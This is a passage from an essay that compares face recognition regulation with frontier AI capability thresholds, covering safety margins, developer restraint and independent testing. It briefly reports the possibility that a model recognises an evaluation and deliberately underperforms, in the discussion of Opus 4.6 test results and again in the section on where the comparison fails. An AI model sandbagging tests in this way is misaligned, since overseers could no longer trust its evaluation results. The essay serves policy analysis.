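However, a developer cannot test its model with every tool and database that somebody might later connect to it. General models also depend less on such additions than face recognition does. A face recognition algorithm can't name anyone without a gallery, whereas Astra could use ordinary testing tools to find unreported flaws in a browser. This dependence should decrease further as models get better at writing their own tools.

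So this lesson carries over only in part. Testers should give a model the tools and access that its users will have, and retest it when those change. But testing a general model on its own reveals much more of the danger than testing a face recognition algorithm without its gallery does.

### The trigger must leave time to act

Suppose legislators consider face search dangerous once the best software ranks the right person first in 99% of searches. If they wait until then to start writing a law, the software will be well past that threshold when the law takes effect. They need to start at a lower accuracy, and how much lower depends on how fast they expect the software to improve.

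If errors halve every T months, they fall by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t months. In NIST's tests, first-rank misses halved about every 13.5 months between 2013 and 2018. At that pace:

- between two tests six months apart, errors fall by a factor of 2^(6/13.5), or 1.36
- over two years of lawmaking, they fall by a factor of 2^(24/13.5), or 3.4

In the worst case, the software reaches the trigger just after a test, so nobody notices for six months and lawmaking starts only then. Over the two delays combined, the miss rate falls by a factor of about 4.7. Legislators who want protection in place at a 1% miss rate should therefore start work when the best software still misses about 4.7%.

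The table repeats the calculation for two slower rates of improvement from the same history. On the strict measure for automatic alerts, misses took about 21.5 months to halve. Between 2010 and 2013, a single developer's errors fell at a rate that would halve them in about 76 months.

| Delay to cover | Halving in 13.5 months | Halving in 21.5 months | Halving in 76 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 1.36 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
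| Two years of lawmaking | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Both | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

On a smooth curve, the best software would have reached 4.7% around July 2013 and 1% around January 2016. A law that took two and a half years would have arrived a month before FindFace. (That is partly luck, since 1% was an arbitrary choice.)

But in July 2013 nobody knew that errors were about to fall so fast. Someone who based the margin on that developer's recent progress would have chosen 1.3. At the pace that followed, software would have used up this margin in just over five months, before the next six-monthly test. Even a margin of 4.7 might not have been enough for every developer, because some cut their misses as much as fivefold between February and June 2018.

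Two years is also optimistic for a law. The EU's ban on scraping faces took effect 13.5 years after the Carnegie Mellon demonstration. If the miss rate halves every 13.5 months, it halves 12 times in that period, falling by a factor of 4,096. For a law to take effect when the miss rate reached 1%, legislators would have had to start work when it was 4,096%, which is impossible.

Frontier developers have used the same idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety buffers that developers measure either in effective compute or in months. Anthropic's original buffer was a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, a model would cross that buffer in about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about five months.

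The arithmetic assumes steady progress, and there are several reasons to expect less of it at the frontier.

**AI can speed up its own development.** In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Doubling the pace squares the margin, so the 4.7 in the table would become about 22.

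**Better tools can suddenly improve an existing model.** GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% needed no new training. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the lesser ability meant to serve as its warning sign. Testing more often would not help in that case.

**The tests give an uneven record.** NIST could repeat its 2013 test exactly. In Anthropic's trials with laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Experts then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues think the drop may be noise from small samples, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. In either case, nobody could calculate a doubling time from these results.

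**The source of progress can change.** Neural networks replaced older face recognition methods within a few years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules based on the scale of a model's initial training could become outdated if developers found other ways to improve their models.

Anterola and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for AI that automates research at a pace of progress at least five times the normal rate, sustained for at least three months. This is clear and measurable, but by the time a model met it, developers would have made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress, and much of the margin the threshold was meant to provide would be gone. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem by also counting an expected speed-up, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

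The main drawback of a wide margin is that developers have to protect models that turn out to be harmless. Legislators who acted in 2013 would have had little to show for it at first, similar to Rosch's complaint about the FTC. Developers can use a smaller margin if they respond faster. OpenAI took less than a month to decide what to do about Astra. If developers test every six months and respond within one month, the margin needed at the 13.5-month pace is only a factor of 1.4. They can respond that quickly only if they have already prepared their safeguards.

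This is the most useful of the six lessons, though the figure of 4.7 does not carry over. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a mathematical model of testing to reach a compatible conclusion. If a cautious government sees minor problems after limited safety tests, the paper recommends that it assume the tests have underestimated the risk and test for abilities beyond those already causing concern.

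### One developer's restraint buys limited time

Google withheld its face search in 2011, and FindFace launched less than five years later. Hill calls Clearview's advantage over the large companies "ethical arbitrage", because it was willing to release what they would not. According to Michigan Public (2023), people expected more services like PimEyes because the United States had no federal law on face recognition.

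Leading AI developers already accept this lesson. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

One company may gain little time by delaying its work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate comes from a model of future progress, so nobody can check it yet, and it does not include any benefit from better security.

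The parallel may be weaker because training a leading AI model takes far more money and specialised hardware than building PimEyes, which two graduates made as a hobby. With fewer possible competitors, a pause by one of them should matter more. In January 2025, Pistillo cited counterevidence from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending only about $5.6 million to train a model that rivalled leading American ones on several tests. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would need to spend.

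A company can also use this lesson as an excuse, by comparing its model only with what rivals already offer and concluding that it adds little danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. By the same reasoning, Google could have justified releasing a face search once PimEyes existed, even though its restraint still kept such a tool from most internet users.

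The record therefore supports the lesson with a qualification: restraint by one company not only delays a capability but also limits how many people can use it. Both effects are temporary, which is a good reason to use the time to agree on common rules. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI development and that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace.

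### Safeguards based on errors expire

If people object to police face recognition only because it makes mistakes, their objection weakens as the software improves. Hill said at UVA Law that the technology would probably soon work almost perfectly, and called the combination of that accuracy and wide use "even more chilling" than false arrests.

Developers of frontier models rely on a model's errors when they argue that it is safe because it isn't good enough to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify such claims, rates this argument as strong if the model is far below the dangerous level, and gives OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It rates the argument as weak for future systems, because a model that could do half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Anterola and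 colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biological weapons. The practical steps are difficult for now, but they treat that difficulty as a temporary protection that somebody has to keep checking.

The objection is that errors do real harm, and reducing them helps people, including those whom police would otherwise wrongly arrest. Mistakes by AI models can also be dangerous. A model that misunderstands an instruction can delete files or attack the wrong computer, and it may do more damage if it is otherwise very capable. It therefore still makes sense to require a person's approval for some actions after a model has become better at most tasks.

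The lesson carries over to one kind of safeguard, the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A developer that relies on this claim should say in advance which test result would invalidate it and which safeguards would replace it. If the developer waits until the model passes the test, it will have to design new safeguards under pressure to release the model.

### Rules on use and data can work without a threshold

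Illinois required consent for face templates in 2008 without deciding how accurate face recognition would have to be. Hill calls it "the rare law that moved faster than the technology". She also describes how Americans in the 1960s worried about wiretaps and tiny hidden microphones, and legislators restricted the recording of conversations. She says this is why most surveillance cameras in American cities still record pictures without sound. Those restrictions didn't need a threshold for how good microphones could get, though microphones have since become far better and cheaper.

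Some rules for AI could work in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers report serious incidents to a government agency. Regulators would then learn about dangers that nobody thought to test for, and the agency could start with a short list of reportable events and add to it later. Legislators would still have to decide which developers must report. Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds based on company size, training cost, test results and number of users. They consider training cost useful only as an easy first filter, and company size a poor guide because small firms can build influential models.

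Such rules work only on people and companies a court can reach, as Clearview's resistance to European regulators shows. The problem is worse for the dangers that frontier safety policies cover, because capability thresholds are supposed to protect people from those who ignore such rules. Making biological weapons is already illegal almost everywhere, and a chatbot's terms of use will not deter someone willing to kill thousands of people.

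Rules on use and data are therefore a good way to deal with surveillance, discrimination and other harms when a court can identify who caused them. Developers' capability thresholds leave out surveillance, so these rules have to provide most of the protection against it. But they can't replace thresholds for an attack that would be over before a regulator began investigating.

### Where the comparison fails

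Face recognition has mostly harmed people one at a time, so a law that arrived late could still protect the next person. Courts, journalists and legislators also had years of cases to learn from. Robert Williams's arrest, for example, was a serious injustice, but it led to a settlement that changed how Detroit's police work. A law passed after an attack that kills thousands of people would come too late for all of them. Anterola and colleagues point out that there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can check an estimate of the risk against real cases. For both reasons, the safety margin is more important for frontier AI than it was for face recognition, and Rosch's policy of waiting for evidence of harm is much more dangerous.

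Face recognition also does one thing, so NIST could measure it with a few error rates, and a better score nearly always meant a more powerful tool. A frontier model can write software, plan experiments and persuade people, and its developer has to guess which of its abilities could become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers will think of them all. They also warn that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. A face recognition algorithm has no aims that could lead it to do this, although its makers could try to tune it for the test. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than it was for an early face recognition system.

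The remaining difference is who does the testing. NIST tested companies' face recognition software publicly, whereas developers run most tests of frontier models themselves, often with private questions. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are one exception. Brundage and colleagues compare self-testing to companies "checking their own homework", and add that developers can influence when outside assessors work and what those assessors publish. An assessment can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it.

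Independent testing would not settle where to set a threshold. NIST measured error rates for 25 years without setting the level at which they became dangerous, because that was not its job. But people with opposite views could at least argue from the same figures. Self-assessment can fail at a more basic level, because companies may decide that the rules don't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies make that decision, and very few complied.

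Experts broadly agree that developers should not set thresholds alone. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
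| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The second was that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Respondents from private companies were less worried than others about the limits of current tests (0.67 against 1.46) and less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a threshold (0.5 against 1.33). They may know the tests better, but they also have more to lose from a bad result.

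The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so it can't show that experts favour them over other kinds of rule. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and they answered before any developer had applied its stronger safeguards to a real model. Even so, their views differ widely from current practice. California's law requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds, but it lets them choose the thresholds themselves.
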